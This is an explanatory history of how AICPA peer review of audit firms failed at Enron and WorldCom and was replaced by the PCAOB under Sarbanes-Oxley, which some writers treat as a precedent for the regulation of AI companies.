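# Enron, AICPA Peer Review and the PCAOB: How a Statute Replaced Self-Regulation of Auditors, and Its Use as a Precedent for AI

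## How audit firms checked one another from 1977 to 2002

From 1977 to 2002, the accounting firms that audited American public companies checked one another's quality controls through peer reviews, which each firm underwent every three years. The accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), ran the programme. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do the checking instead. Some writers on AI governance now treat this change as a precedent, and expect voluntary self-governance by AI companies to give way to law after it, too, fails.

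### What an audit is for

An audit is an outside accountant's examination of a company's financial statements, ending in a published opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. Managers prepare the statements, and investors and lenders, who cannot inspect the books themselves, rely on them to decide where to put their money. Federal law has required public companies to have audits since the 1930s, but it leaves the company to hire and pay the auditor.

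An auditor's fee and reappointment depend on the same managers from whom the auditor is supposed to be independent, as Harold Williams told a conference of accountants in *Professional Self-Governance* (Williams, 1978). Williams was then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. Investors can't easily correct for this conflict, because a careful audit and a careless one may end in the same standard wording, so somebody has to look at how the auditor works.

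Congress faced this question while drafting the securities laws in 1933. One option was a corps of government auditors. Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the firm Haskins & Sells, argued for private accountants instead. He told the Senate banking committee that they audited companies' controllers, the officers who keep the accounts. "Who audits you?" asked Senator Alben Barkley. "Our conscience," said Carter (Fritz 2012, *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*). *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen 1978) credits Carter with turning Congress away from government auditors, but also found that Congress had few specific intentions about auditors' duties.

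The SEC then left auditing standards to the profession. Charles Niemeier, a PCAOB member giving his personal views in the PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* (2007), traces later scandals to that choice. His early example is McKesson & Robbins, whose managers hid their theft of company money in the 1930s by inventing about $20 million of inventory and customer debts. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had neither checked the inventory nor confirmed the debts with customers. It said in its defence that management had told it to skip some of these procedures. The company's president had decided how far the audit should go, and he turned out to be at the centre of the fraud.

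### The scandals of the 1970s and the AICPA's offer

The arrangement lasted, with adjustments, until the 1970s. Then the Penn Central railroad collapsed in the largest bankruptcy since the 1930s. Neither its accounts nor its auditor's reports had shown how much trouble it was in. The SEC investigated the auditor, Peat Marwick & Mitchell, over Penn Central and four other audits. It found many signs of deception in the firm's own files and concluded that the firm had been too ready to accept managers' justifications. Around the same time, Senate hearings revealed that American companies had been bribing foreign officials and hiding the payments from their auditors.

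Two congressional inquiries followed, one under Representative John Moss and the other under Senator Lee Metcalf. In December 1976 Metcalf's staff published a study, *The Accounting Establishment*, which charged that the big firms monopolised the audits of large corporations and lacked independence from their clients. At hearings in 1977 the profession promised to reform itself. That September the AICPA created an SEC Practice Section (SECPS) for firms that audited public companies and required its members to undergo peer review. It also created a Public Oversight Board (POB) of non-auditors to oversee the section. Metcalf's subcommittee agreed to let the profession try, but Metcalf wrote to Williams that he expected progress from "those who told us they could do the job themselves".

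Moss was less patient, and on 16 June 1978 he and four colleagues introduced the Public Accounting Regulatory Act. The bill would have created a body for accountants based on the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), through which stockbrokers regulated themselves under SEC supervision. Firms auditing financial statements filed with the SEC would have had to register with the body, which could have disciplined them. The SEC Historical Society's *Congress Gets Involved* calls this "somewhat similar" to the PCAOB. Both designs rest on a statute and compulsory registration, but the NASD judged misconduct through committees of its own members, so a body that copied it closely would have let accountants rule on each other's misconduct.

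The bill never reached the House floor, according to the Public Oversight Board's *In the Public Interest* (1993). Roberta Karmel, an SEC commissioner, had thought it unlikely to pass, because the public distrusted government about as much as it distrusted accountants and blamed regulation for adding to inflation. Moss was also about to retire, and the SEC did not ask for a law. In its *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1978), the agency described the profession's efforts as not wholly satisfactory but promising enough to continue, and threatened to withdraw support if peer review fell short.

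Besides the wish to avoid a statute, there was a positive case for self-regulation. Robert Mautz, who joined the POB in 1981 and served on it for fifteen years, argued in a 1983 work that fellow practitioners understand the risks and pressures of auditing as outsiders can't, and that self-regulation serves the public better because it concentrates on remedy and improvement (quoted in Okajima 2018, *PCAOB Audit Regulation in a Historical Perspective*). This reasoning helps explain much of the design of peer review, which was meant to fix firms more than to punish them.

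### One review from start to finish

The firm under review chose its reviewer. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm, as nearly all did. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, of which 914 were done by other firms, 73 by associations and 14 by AICPA teams. Because the firm chose its own reviewer, peer review had the same conflict of interest as the audit itself.

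The AICPA limited who could conduct a review. Two firms could not review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breach of this rule in their sample. The review team's leader had to be a partner in an SECPS firm who still worked on audits, and the reviewing firm needed an unmodified opinion from its own review.

The reviewers started with the firm's quality-control system, which consisted of its rules on independence, staffing, training, accepting clients, conducting audits and monitoring the system itself. They then chose a cross-section of offices and audits, giving extra weight to the riskiest. They could choose fewer if the firm's own inspections looked sound. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record what they did and found. For each audit, they noted whether anything suggested that the client's financial statements broke accounting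 rules or that the firm had lacked grounds for its opinion.

Reviewers judged whether a firm had a system that ought to produce sound audits and whether its staff followed it. They did not redo the audits. Hilary and Lennox point out that a firm preparing for review might hide deficiencies by improving its paperwork and training staff in how to answer questions. When reviewers found a bad audit, the firm had to do the missing work, or withdraw its opinion and advise the client to correct its accounts.

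Charles Bowsher, the POB's last chairman, told the Senate in March 2002 that review teams did not examine audits that were under investigation or in litigation. Those are presumably the audits most likely to have gone wrong. Williams had warned in 1978 that excluding them automatically "could place a major cloud over the review process". The SEC accepted that some exclusions might be justified, but wanted reviewers to decide on them under the POB's oversight.

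At the end the team issued one opinion for the whole firm, whatever its size:

- **Clean:** no significant weakness. "Significant" meant more than a remote possibility that the firm had departed from professional standards.
- **Unmodified, with weaknesses:** significant but not serious problems. In one case, several clients' statements lacked required disclosures on matters such as credit risk and long-term debt.
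- **Modified:** serious weaknesses.
- **Adverse:** very serious weaknesses. In one case, five of the six audits that the team examined were substandard.

Reviewers set out the weaknesses in a letter of comments, and the firm had to reply in writing to each one, describing what it had done or planned to do. The Public Oversight Board counted in 1993 that about 80% of reviews had produced an unmodified opinion with a letter attached, so criticism was routine even when the opinion was favourable. The SECPS's peer review committee considered the opinion, the letter and the reply, and no review was official until the committee accepted them. It could insist on conditions, such as a return visit by the team leader. The documents then went into a public file at the AICPA's offices in New York, which held only each firm's latest review. The AICPA told Hilary and Lennox that it kept no copies of earlier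 reviews, so outsiders could not use the file to follow a firm's record over time.

### Who stood above the reviewers

*The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes a fragmented system in which several bodies oversaw the review teams. None of the profession's own bodies could subpoena records or witnesses.

| Body | Members | Task | What it could not do |
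|---|---|---|---|
| SECPS executive committee | Accountants | Set membership rules and dues; imposed sanctions on firms | Take away a licence to practise |
| Peer review committee | Accountants | Accepted reviews and followed up corrections | Punish a firm itself, beyond requiring corrections |
| Quality control inquiry committee | Accountants | Examined a firm's controls after an alleged audit failure | Decide whether the audit had failed |
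| AICPA ethics committee | 16 practitioners, 5 public members | Disciplined individual accountants | Go beyond penalties tied to AICPA membership |
| POB | Five non-auditors | Watched over peer review and the inquiry committee | Overrule the SECPS, or oversee ethics cases |
| SEC | Government commissioners | Sampled review papers and the POB's files | Require peer review by rule, as it understood its powers |

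The inquiry committee, founded in 1979, partly filled the gap left by the exclusion of litigated audits. A firm had to report a lawsuit alleging a deficient audit of a public company within 30 days. A small task force then read the complaint, questioned the firm about its controls, and could order a special review of other audits the same people had done. It did not try to determine who was to blame. The POB defended this restriction by arguing that working papers can't reveal what an auditor never knew, so a fair verdict would need the client's records and testimony, which only courts and government agencies could compel. The argument is reasonable, but the restriction meant that the profession's quickest inquiry could not establish whether an audit had failed.

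The ethics committee was responsible for deciding who was to blame. The law did not protect the confidentiality of its files, so in fairness to the accused it waited for lawsuits and government investigations to finish. According to the GAO, this wait was generally two to three years for auditors of public companies, and the committee's own investigation then took another 18 months on average. The proceedings were confidential, and the public could not always find out whether anyone had been penalized.

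The heaviest sanction a firm faced was expulsion from the SECPS. As of 1993 it was also the only formal sanction the section had ever used; the POB said that firms generally corrected problems voluntarily. Until 1990 membership was optional, so an expelled firm could go on auditing public companies. That year the AICPA changed its bylaws so that accountants at a firm with public clients would lose their AICPA membership if the firm stayed outside the section. They could still practise, because only state boards could revoke a licence. In 1993 some sole practitioners and small firms were still auditing public companies without ever having had a peer review.

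The POB's influence depended mostly on persuasion and publicity. Its staff read every review and often secured changes to the team, the report or the corrections. But it had no direct authority over the section, whose members' dues funded the POB, and a charter adopted in 2001 capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. The reviewers did not work for the POB either. In 2000, a panel it had appointed recommended that reviewers treat the POB, not the reviewed firm, as their primary client. The AICPA declined because its own peer review committee ran the programme.

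The original plan gave the SEC no routine access to review papers, so the agency had to argue for it. The SEC (1980) was still telling Congress that it needed "meaningful access" to the papers. By 1993 its staff were inspecting a sample of them.

### Early doubts and early results

John Burton, a Columbia professor and former chief accountant of the SEC, told a House committee in 1978 that peer review was "likely to be seen as a process of mutual back scratching". He also doubted that a part-time POB could substitute for statutory regulation. Williams was more hopeful, but he said the programme would succeed only if the POB was independent, willing to criticise in public, and free from obstruction. He warned that self-regulation was most likely to fail when serious problems surfaced at one or more of the major firms.

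Bowsher concluded in 2002 that both men's warnings had come true and that the system needed replacing. But he thought the early reviews had led to substantive improvements in quality controls at firms "large and small".

The Public Oversight Board cited figures to support a similar view. Of roughly 300 firms first reviewed in 1991, 25% had significantly flawed quality controls, while 93% of firms undergoing a repeat review had satisfactory ones. The board called this strong evidence that peer review worked, but it is weaker than that because the two groups were different firms. Most of the newcomers had joined only because of the 1990 bylaw, and firms that had volunteered earlier may have been better run to begin with. The comparison also provides little evidence about the largest firms, nearly all of which had joined by 1978, and Williams expected self-regulation to break down at firms of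 that size.

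## Why peer review did not stop the failures at Enron and WorldCom

### Two frauds and one auditor

Enron and WorldCom had the same auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the "Big Five" accounting firms. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, used partnerships that its own executives ran to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it restated its results, which cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded everyday running costs as long-term investments. In June 2002 it admitted to $3.8 billion of misstatements, and the total later grew to about $11 billion.

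In *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a PCAOB board member put shareholders' losses at about $67 billion for Enron and $180 billion for WorldCom. False accounts did not cause all of these losses. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, pointed out that Enron's shares had lost two thirds of their value before anyone at the SEC questioned its accounting.

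In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Other large firms had also come to depend on such work. According to SEC figures that the PCAOB member cited, auditing fell from 70% of the major firms' revenue in 1977 to 30% in 2000. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts might therefore lose the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. The SEC tightened its rules in November 2000 but did not ban auditors from designing their clients' information systems or doing their internal audits.

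Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents in late October and early November 2001, after the SEC had begun an informal inquiry into Enron but before it had served Andersen with a subpoena. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. Almost nothing was left of the firm when the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005. The Court found that the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

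### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Andersen had passed its peer reviews. Deloitte & Touche, another Big Five firm, reviewed it in 1998 without reporting any problems and reviewed it again in 2001. Enron announced its restatement less than a week before Deloitte was due to present the findings of the second review to Andersen's managers. Until that announcement, Deloitte had not selected any audits from Andersen's Houston office, which was mainly responsible for auditing Enron, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

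Deloitte then extended its work by examining a sample of Houston audits and reading Andersen's policies and training materials on the subjects of the restatement, such as off-balance-sheet partnerships and energy contracts. It also checked how auditors in Houston and three other offices had handled those subjects. But it did not examine the Enron audits, because Andersen now faced lawsuits over them and peer reviews normally excluded audits in litigation.

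Deloitte's review of Andersen covered 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte criticised Andersen's documentation of some procedures, its communication with clients' audit committees, and its management representation letters, in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor (Accountancy Age, *Andersen audits slated by DTT*). Deloitte still gave an unmodified opinion. Andersen publicised the review in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, as "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history".

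The POB's staff oversaw the review closely and agreed with the unmodified opinion. They spent about 700 hours on it, visited most of the offices that Deloitte visited, and attended the closing meetings for Houston and for the whole firm.

The litigation rule doesn't fully explain why Deloitte missed Enron, since the rule applied only after the restatement. Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients, and Deloitte was free to review its audit before then, but Deloitte's sample left out the entire office that handled it. The rule explains even less about WorldCom, whose false accounts came to light about six months after the opinion. A likelier obstacle there was that reviewers read samples of working papers and did not redo audits.

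The quality control inquiry committee was responsible for examining the Enron audits, and on 17 January 2002 the POB asked it to act. When the POB wrote its final report that spring, the committee had read the lawsuits but had not yet met with Andersen.

### KPMG and the SEC's unfinished report

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reviewed KPMG in 1999 and found many breaches of auditing standards. In five cases, the SEC thought that conflicts of interest with the client should have invalidated the audit. The SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, wrote to the POB about the review in March 2000, and the *Wall Street Journal* obtained the letter. According to the letter, the findings were the worst for any large firm in 15 years. The newspaper reported that the Big Five nevertheless kept giving one another high marks in public.

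SEC staff drafting a report for Arthur Levitt, the agency's chairman until 2001, concluded that peer reviews of the Big Five had often found major mistakes that the final assessments ignored. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which summarises the *Journal*'s story, quotes an SEC spokeswoman saying that the project "just petered out" when Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001. Pitt had been a lawyer for all of the Big Five and for the AICPA, but there was no specific information that he had cancelled the report.

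The public knows of this draft mainly through the press, so it is weaker evidence than a published report would be. But the SEC had also become less willing to praise peer review publicly. The Public Oversight Board noticed that the SEC's annual reports for 2000 and 2001 did not assess whether the programme was effective, as some earlier reports had.

### Why the reviews found so little

Few people now dispute that self-regulation failed. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the scandals revealed its failure. It is less clear which of the system's weaknesses caused it.

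Critics mostly blamed the firms' leniency toward one another. The largest firms chose their reviewers from a very small group. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, PwC reviewed KPMG, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young. The ban on reciprocal reviews stopped two firms from trading favours directly, but every reviewer knew that another firm in the group would soon be reading its own files. Bowsher told the Senate that people had come to call the process "clubby".

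Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers reported more problems when they competed with the firm under review, which looks more like rivalry than collusion. But it also meant that a firm could expect a more favorable opinion if it hired a reviewer from another part of the country. Review teams appointed by the AICPA were harsher than other reviewers, although there were only 14 such teams. Both findings suggest that the opinion depended partly on who chose the reviewer.

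Reviewers sometimes faulted a national firm. In the programme's last full year, Ernst & Young gave a modified report to McGladrey & Pullen, which was smaller than the Big Five, but none of the substandard audits behind that report involved a company registered with the SEC. PwC, Ernst & Young and Andersen, the three Big Five firms that underwent full reviews in the programme's last two years, all received unmodified opinions.

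Reviewers also had few specific standards for judging a firm. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the POB had appointed in 1998 at Levitt's request, reported in August 2000. According to GAO, the panel considered the profession's quality-control standards so broad that a firm with weak practices could still get a favourable opinion. The panel wanted more specific standards, above all for the largest firms. An AICPA task force leaned towards adding detail to an accompanying guide instead, because the same standards had to suit firms of every size.

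Peer review excluded disputed audits, and the inquiry committee was poorly equipped to make up for this. It did not meet the people who had done these audits and only occasionally read their working papers. It relied on public documents and on what the firm's other staff told it.

Discipline was slower still, because the AICPA's ethics committee waited for lawsuits to end. From January 2001, the SECPS tried to protect the public during the delay. When the inquiry committee referred a case and the ethics committee deferred it, the audit firm had to dismiss or retire the partner in charge, take the partner off public-company audits, or supervise those audits more closely. The POB and the SECPS told GAO that any of these would effectively end a partner's career. That is hard to believe of closer supervision, which let the partner keep auditing public companies. By March 2002, the rule had applied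 to three cases. One firm had taken its partner off public-company audits, another had chosen closer supervision, and the third had not yet decided. A partner who moved to a firm outside the SECPS escaped the restrictions.

### Three obstructions

The POB might have pressed for something better, but it depended on the firms for money and documents. In his testimony of March 2002, Bowsher cited three events that had impeded its work. The Public Oversight Board sets them out in detail:

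- **The firms cut off money.** In December 1999 Turner asked the POB to check whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. Two weeks after the POB agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations. The POB began work, but in May 2000 the SECPS refused to pay for it. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the board.
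- **They stalled the replacement.** In June 2000 the Big Five agreed with the SEC that the POB would carry out narrower reviews. The POB requested documents in July 2001. By mid-January 2002 it still did not have them, nor had the firms signed a confidentiality agreement, and the reviews never took place.
- **They resisted a charter.** The POB wanted a formal charter to secure its independence. Negotiations lasted from December 1999 to February 2001, largely because the AICPA and the big firms objected to various terms. The charter they finally accepted contained the $5.2 million cap on the POB's budget.

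The cap probably did less harm than the other two. GAO calculated that the cap was more than 50% above the POB's regular spending, though special studies had brought total spending for 2000 to within about $700,000 of the cap. The charter also allowed the POB to ask for more money, and the POB thought the restrictions should not have stopped it from operating. Levitt had accepted the cap to get the firms to sign, but the Panel on Audit Effectiveness had considered "no-strings-attached" funding essential.

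The refusal to pay in May 2000 was more serious because it stopped, about 18 months before Enron's restatement, an investigation that the SEC had asked for. It is uncertain whether that investigation would have helped Enron's shareholders, because it would have tested whether Andersen obeyed independence rules that then allowed an auditor to earn large consulting fees from the same client. The firms did not all behave alike, and several of the Big Five supported the POB during the dispute over its charter.

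The AICPA did accept some reforms. It let the POB oversee the setting of auditing standards. It also agreed to test extra checks on the largest firms in the years between their full reviews, and was still running those tests when Enron collapsed.

### Evidence that the opinions were informative

The main statistical study of peer review is more favourable. Hilary and Lennox tested whether public companies acted on the opinions when they hired and dismissed auditors. Of the 1,001 reviews in their sample, 95.9% ended in an unmodified opinion, 3.4% in a modified one and 0.7% in an adverse one. Reviewers were less indulgent than this suggests, since more than half of the unmodified opinions listed at least one weakness. The study then followed each firm for 12 months:

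| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms that gained clients | Firms that lost clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

Hilary and Lennox think these figures probably mean that companies learned something from the opinions. The figures could also mean that bad firms were already losing clients and the reviewers merely confirmed their reputation, but Hilary and Lennox found no link between a firm's opinion and its client gains or losses in the 12 months before the opinion came out. Afterwards, clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls at the audit firm, but not to visible ones.

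The opinions were also consistent with an outside measure of quality. Thirty-three of the firms had audited companies that the SEC later cited for misleading accounts, and those firms were less likely than the others to have clean opinions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide which audits to investigate.

Hilary and Lennox conclude that peer review opinions gave credible information about the quality of audit firms. Their case is fairly good for small firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one public client, and about a third had no public clients. But the result for bad opinions rests on only 41 firms, most of which had no net change in clients. The percentages can also mislead because many firms had so few clients. The formula divides the change by the number of clients plus one, so a firm that lost its only client is recorded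 as having a 50% fall.

The study has much less bearing on Enron and WorldCom. Its sample included seven national firms but not Andersen, whose review ended just as the Enron scandal began. The pattern held across groups of firms of different sizes, but seven firms are too few for a separate test of the largest. If the Big Five all received unmodified opinions, a company choosing among them could learn little from those opinions. Hilary and Lennox also warn that modified and adverse opinions may have been so rare because some reviewers failed to detect serious problems.

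### The defence of Andersen

Some accountants think Andersen's audits were not the problem. In *Rush to judgment*, Morrison (2004) argues that Enron's executives committed the fraud inside partnerships that Andersen did not audit. KPMG audited two of them, and a third, Chewco, apparently had no auditor. Enron could leave Chewco out of its accounts only if outsiders had put enough of their own money into it, and a secret side agreement meant that they had not. Thomas Bauer, an Andersen partner, testified that he asked for the papers on Chewco's formation and that an Enron employee told him the company did not have them and could not get them. When Andersen learned the truth, it alerted the authorities, withdrew its opinion and required Enron to correct its accounts. Morrison, who began her career at Andersen and is married to a retired partner, says that no audit can detect fraud when a client's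 employees and its banks collude.

This defence of the Chewco audit is reasonable up to a point, but an auditor who cannot see the papers behind a major transaction can refuse to approve the accounts. Morrison also acknowledges that Andersen misjudged the accounting for another Enron entity, an error of $100 million that made up about a fifth of the restatement. Enron also overstated its shareholders' equity by $172 million in 2000, which Andersen missed because the amount was smaller than its audit was designed to catch.

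Morrison also defends a memo of February 2001 in which Andersen staff discussed fees of up to $100 million a year from Enron. She points out that they were asking whether the fees threatened their independence. They decided that the amount was not a concern as long as the services were suitable, which shows how normal large consulting fees had come to seem. She maintains that the documents staff shredded were duplicates, old magazines and requests for charitable donations. The Supreme Court's ruling supports her complaint that the prosecution was flawed, but the court did not rule on the quality of the audits.

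If Morrison is right about collusion, peer review deserves less blame too, because reviewers who read an auditor's files can't find what the client hid from the auditor. But deceitful clients and poor audits often went together. The inquiry committee summarised 177 of its closed cases. It had seen signs of management fraud in 65 of them, and in 34 of those it also questioned the auditor's work.

### The POB dissolves itself

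On 17 January 2002 Pitt announced a plan for a new private body to monitor and discipline auditors. Most of its members would come from outside the profession and its money from private sources, but he gave few other details. He had worked out the plan with the AICPA and the Big Five, whose chief executives had been meeting him privately since early December.

The POB had twice asked to take part and had twice been assured that it would. A few hours before Pitt's press conference, the AICPA's president, Barry Melancon, told Bowsher by telephone that the POB would have no role in the new system. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objected that the industry was designing its own regulation "in negotiations with its former lawyer".

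Three days later the POB voted unanimously to dissolve. Its members thought they could no longer oversee the profession effectively, and that staying on would mislead the public and suggest that they approved of Pitt's plan. They compared themselves to an auditor who resigns over a fundamental disagreement with a client. Before closing on 1 May 2002, the POB urged Congress to create a statutory body whose reviewers could examine any audit they chose and whose funding would come from public companies, so that auditors could not withhold it.

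Two years earlier, neither the POB nor its panel had thought Congress was likely to pass such a law. On 3 May, seven weeks before WorldCom's admission, Congress's own investigators asked for one. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate banking committee (GAO's *Accounting Profession* (2002)), they judged the self-regulatory system "broken", faulted the SEC's oversight too, and called for the government to create a new body to oversee auditors.

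## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put in its place, and how it has performed

### From the House bill to the Act

When GAO wrote its letter, the House of Representatives had already passed a bill, by 334 votes to 90 on 24 April 2002. In *House passes bill to change regulation of accounting profession*, the AICPA called the bill's reforms "unprecedented and rigorous" and promised to cooperate with the new regulator. The profession had feared stricter reforms. According to Lyke (2002), in *Auditing and Its Regulators*, the AICPA and the largest firms generally opposed strict outside oversight and mostly preferred the House bill to the Senate's.

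The House bill required the SEC to recognise a private oversight body and left much of the body's design to the agency. It also banned auditors from designing their clients' information systems or doing their internal audits, the two services the SEC had declined to ban in 2000. The Senate bill created the oversight board itself, defined its powers and banned a longer list of services.

The Senate's stricter bill was a response to Enron and Andersen, since the banking committee approved it by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June, a week before WorldCom admitted its misstatements. Opposition disappeared after that admission, so the common view that Enron alone would have brought a weaker law and that WorldCom's disclosure decided the matter is about half right. The full Senate passed the bill on 15 July by 97 votes to 0 (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 176*). On 24 July negotiators from the two chambers agreed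 on a final version, which Lyke notes largely followed the Senate's. The next day the House approved it by 423 to 3 (Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 854* (2002)) and the Senate, voting again, by 99 to 0 (Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (2002)). President Bush signed it on 30 July.

The April vote suggests that Congress would probably have passed some law without WorldCom, but it's much less clear that the Senate's version would have survived negotiations with the House. A severe bear market also put pressure on Congress that summer, and the Los Angeles Times reported that legislators were worried about the political fallout. On 26 June the SEC proposed an alternative, rules for a private board similar to Pitt's plan, and auditors might have ended up with that board if Congress had stalled.

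### What changed

| | Peer review until 2002 | The PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The audit firm, in nearly all cases | The PCAOB, which sends its own staff |
| Who pays | The reviewed firm paid the reviewer; audit firms' dues funded the POB | Public companies, in proportion to their market value, and now also brokers and dealers |
| Who sits on the board | Five non-auditors on the POB, which could not overrule the accountants' committees | Five full-time members appointed by the SEC, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified accountants |
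| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years for others |
| Audits in litigation | Normally excluded | Open to inspection |
| What the public sees | An overall opinion, the weaknesses found and the firm's reply | Deficient audits, without clients' names; no overall opinion; criticism of quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problem |
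| Sanctions | Corrective measures or expulsion from the SECPS | Fines, bans on individuals and loss of registration |
| Who writes the standards | The AICPA | The PCAOB, subject to SEC approval |

A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies, so a firm that loses its registration can no longer audit them. Expulsion from the SECPS never had that effect. The PCAOB can demand working papers and testimony from any registered firm. The Act also keeps the PCAOB's files out of private lawsuits, so the PCAOB does not have to wait for the courts the way the AICPA's ethics committee did. But disciplinary hearings are normally secret, and a firm under investigation can keep auditing public companies without its clients knowing about the charges.

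The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC must approve its budget and rules. Audit firms can no longer cut off the regulator's funding, as they did to the POB in 2000, but the arrangement makes the PCAOB heavily dependent on the SEC.

Some accountants thought Congress had given up too much expertise. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, quoted in *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010), called the choice of full-time inspectors over practising partners "a very significant trade-off". However, the inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice. Peer review continues under the AICPA, mainly for firms' audits of private companies.

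### How an inspection works

The PCAOB chooses which of a firm's audits to examine, most because they look risky and some at random, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The "Big Four" are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC, the large firms that remained after Andersen's collapse. In 2025 inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm. A firm knows in advance when the inspectors will come.

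Inspectors concentrate on the parts of an audit that matter most to the client's accounts rather than redoing the whole audit. At Deloitte in 2025, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits and found deficiencies in three. When inspectors think they have found a problem, they describe it to the firm on a comment form, and the firm replies in writing.

The staff then draft a report. The firm has 30 days to challenge it before the board, which may change the findings, and another 30 days after the final version to ask the SEC for a review. The published report sorts deficiencies by type:

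- **Part I.A:** the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, or on the client's internal controls, which are the company's own checks against error and fraud in its books.
- **Part I.B:** the auditor broke other standards or rules.
- **Part I.C:** the auditor may have broken the rules on independence from the client.

Three of the 64 Deloitte audits that the PCAOB inspected had a Part I.A deficiency. The PCAOB warns in its report on the firm that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong, because an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct. The share of deficient audits is also a poor estimate of the firm's overall error rate, since inspectors look for risky audits.

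Part II of the report contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, and the public rarely sees it. Under the Act, a criticism stays secret if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. This rule gives firms a reason to act quickly, but it also means that investors seldom learn about the kind of weakness that peer reviewers used to publish. A firm may tell its clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, but the committees have to think to ask.

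### Whether inspections have improved audits

Clients took little notice of the PCAOB's early inspection reports. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 of them, which listed 731 weaknesses; 250 of the reports listed none. The number of weaknesses did not predict whether a firm gained or lost clients, even after they allowed for the number expected from the firm's client list and its earlier peer review opinions. Clients had reacted to peer review opinions before the PCAOB took over, so Lennox and Pittman conclude that outsiders now know less about the quality of audit firms. They attribute the change to the PCAOB withholding its overall assessment and the quality-control weaknesses it finds, because clients had responded mainly to those parts of peer review reports.

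The same study supports the old system's critics on another point. Firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, whereas they could not change their PCAOB inspectors. When inspections began, the firms with the worst peer review records were also more likely to leave the AICPA's programme. The PCAOB used old peer review reports to find weak firms for its first inspections, so it evidently considered the reports informative.

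Clients' reactions are an imperfect test, however. A company with something to hide may not want a stricter auditor, and an audit firm may fix its problems without its clients hearing of them. Lennox and Pittman also summarise two early studies that looked at the accounts themselves. Hermanson and colleagues read 316 reports on small audit firms and found that 22 inspections, or 7%, had led a client to correct its published accounts. Gunny and Zhang found that companies' earnings figures were less reliable where PCAOB inspectors had reported breaches of accounting rules, but found no significant link of this kind for peer reviews.

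Later research is more favourable to inspections. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) examined the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Only some of these auditors faced inspection, because some governments, including China's, had kept PCAOB inspectors out. The auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections became possible. The evidence is fairly strong because both groups audited companies listed on the same markets.

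*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once the inspection regime applied to its auditor, presumably because investors trusted the figures more. The regime reached different companies at different times, which made it possible to separate its effect from general market trends.

Some of the improvement may have come from weak auditors leaving the market. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 public clients left after the Act. These firms were worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive. It is hard to credit inspections alone, because other parts of the Act took effect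 at about the same time.

### Old problems under the new system

KPMG cheated on its PCAOB inspections after doing badly in them. From 2015 it hired PCAOB staff who brought or obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG partners used the lists to review and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the leak to the authorities in 2017 and dismissed several partners. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

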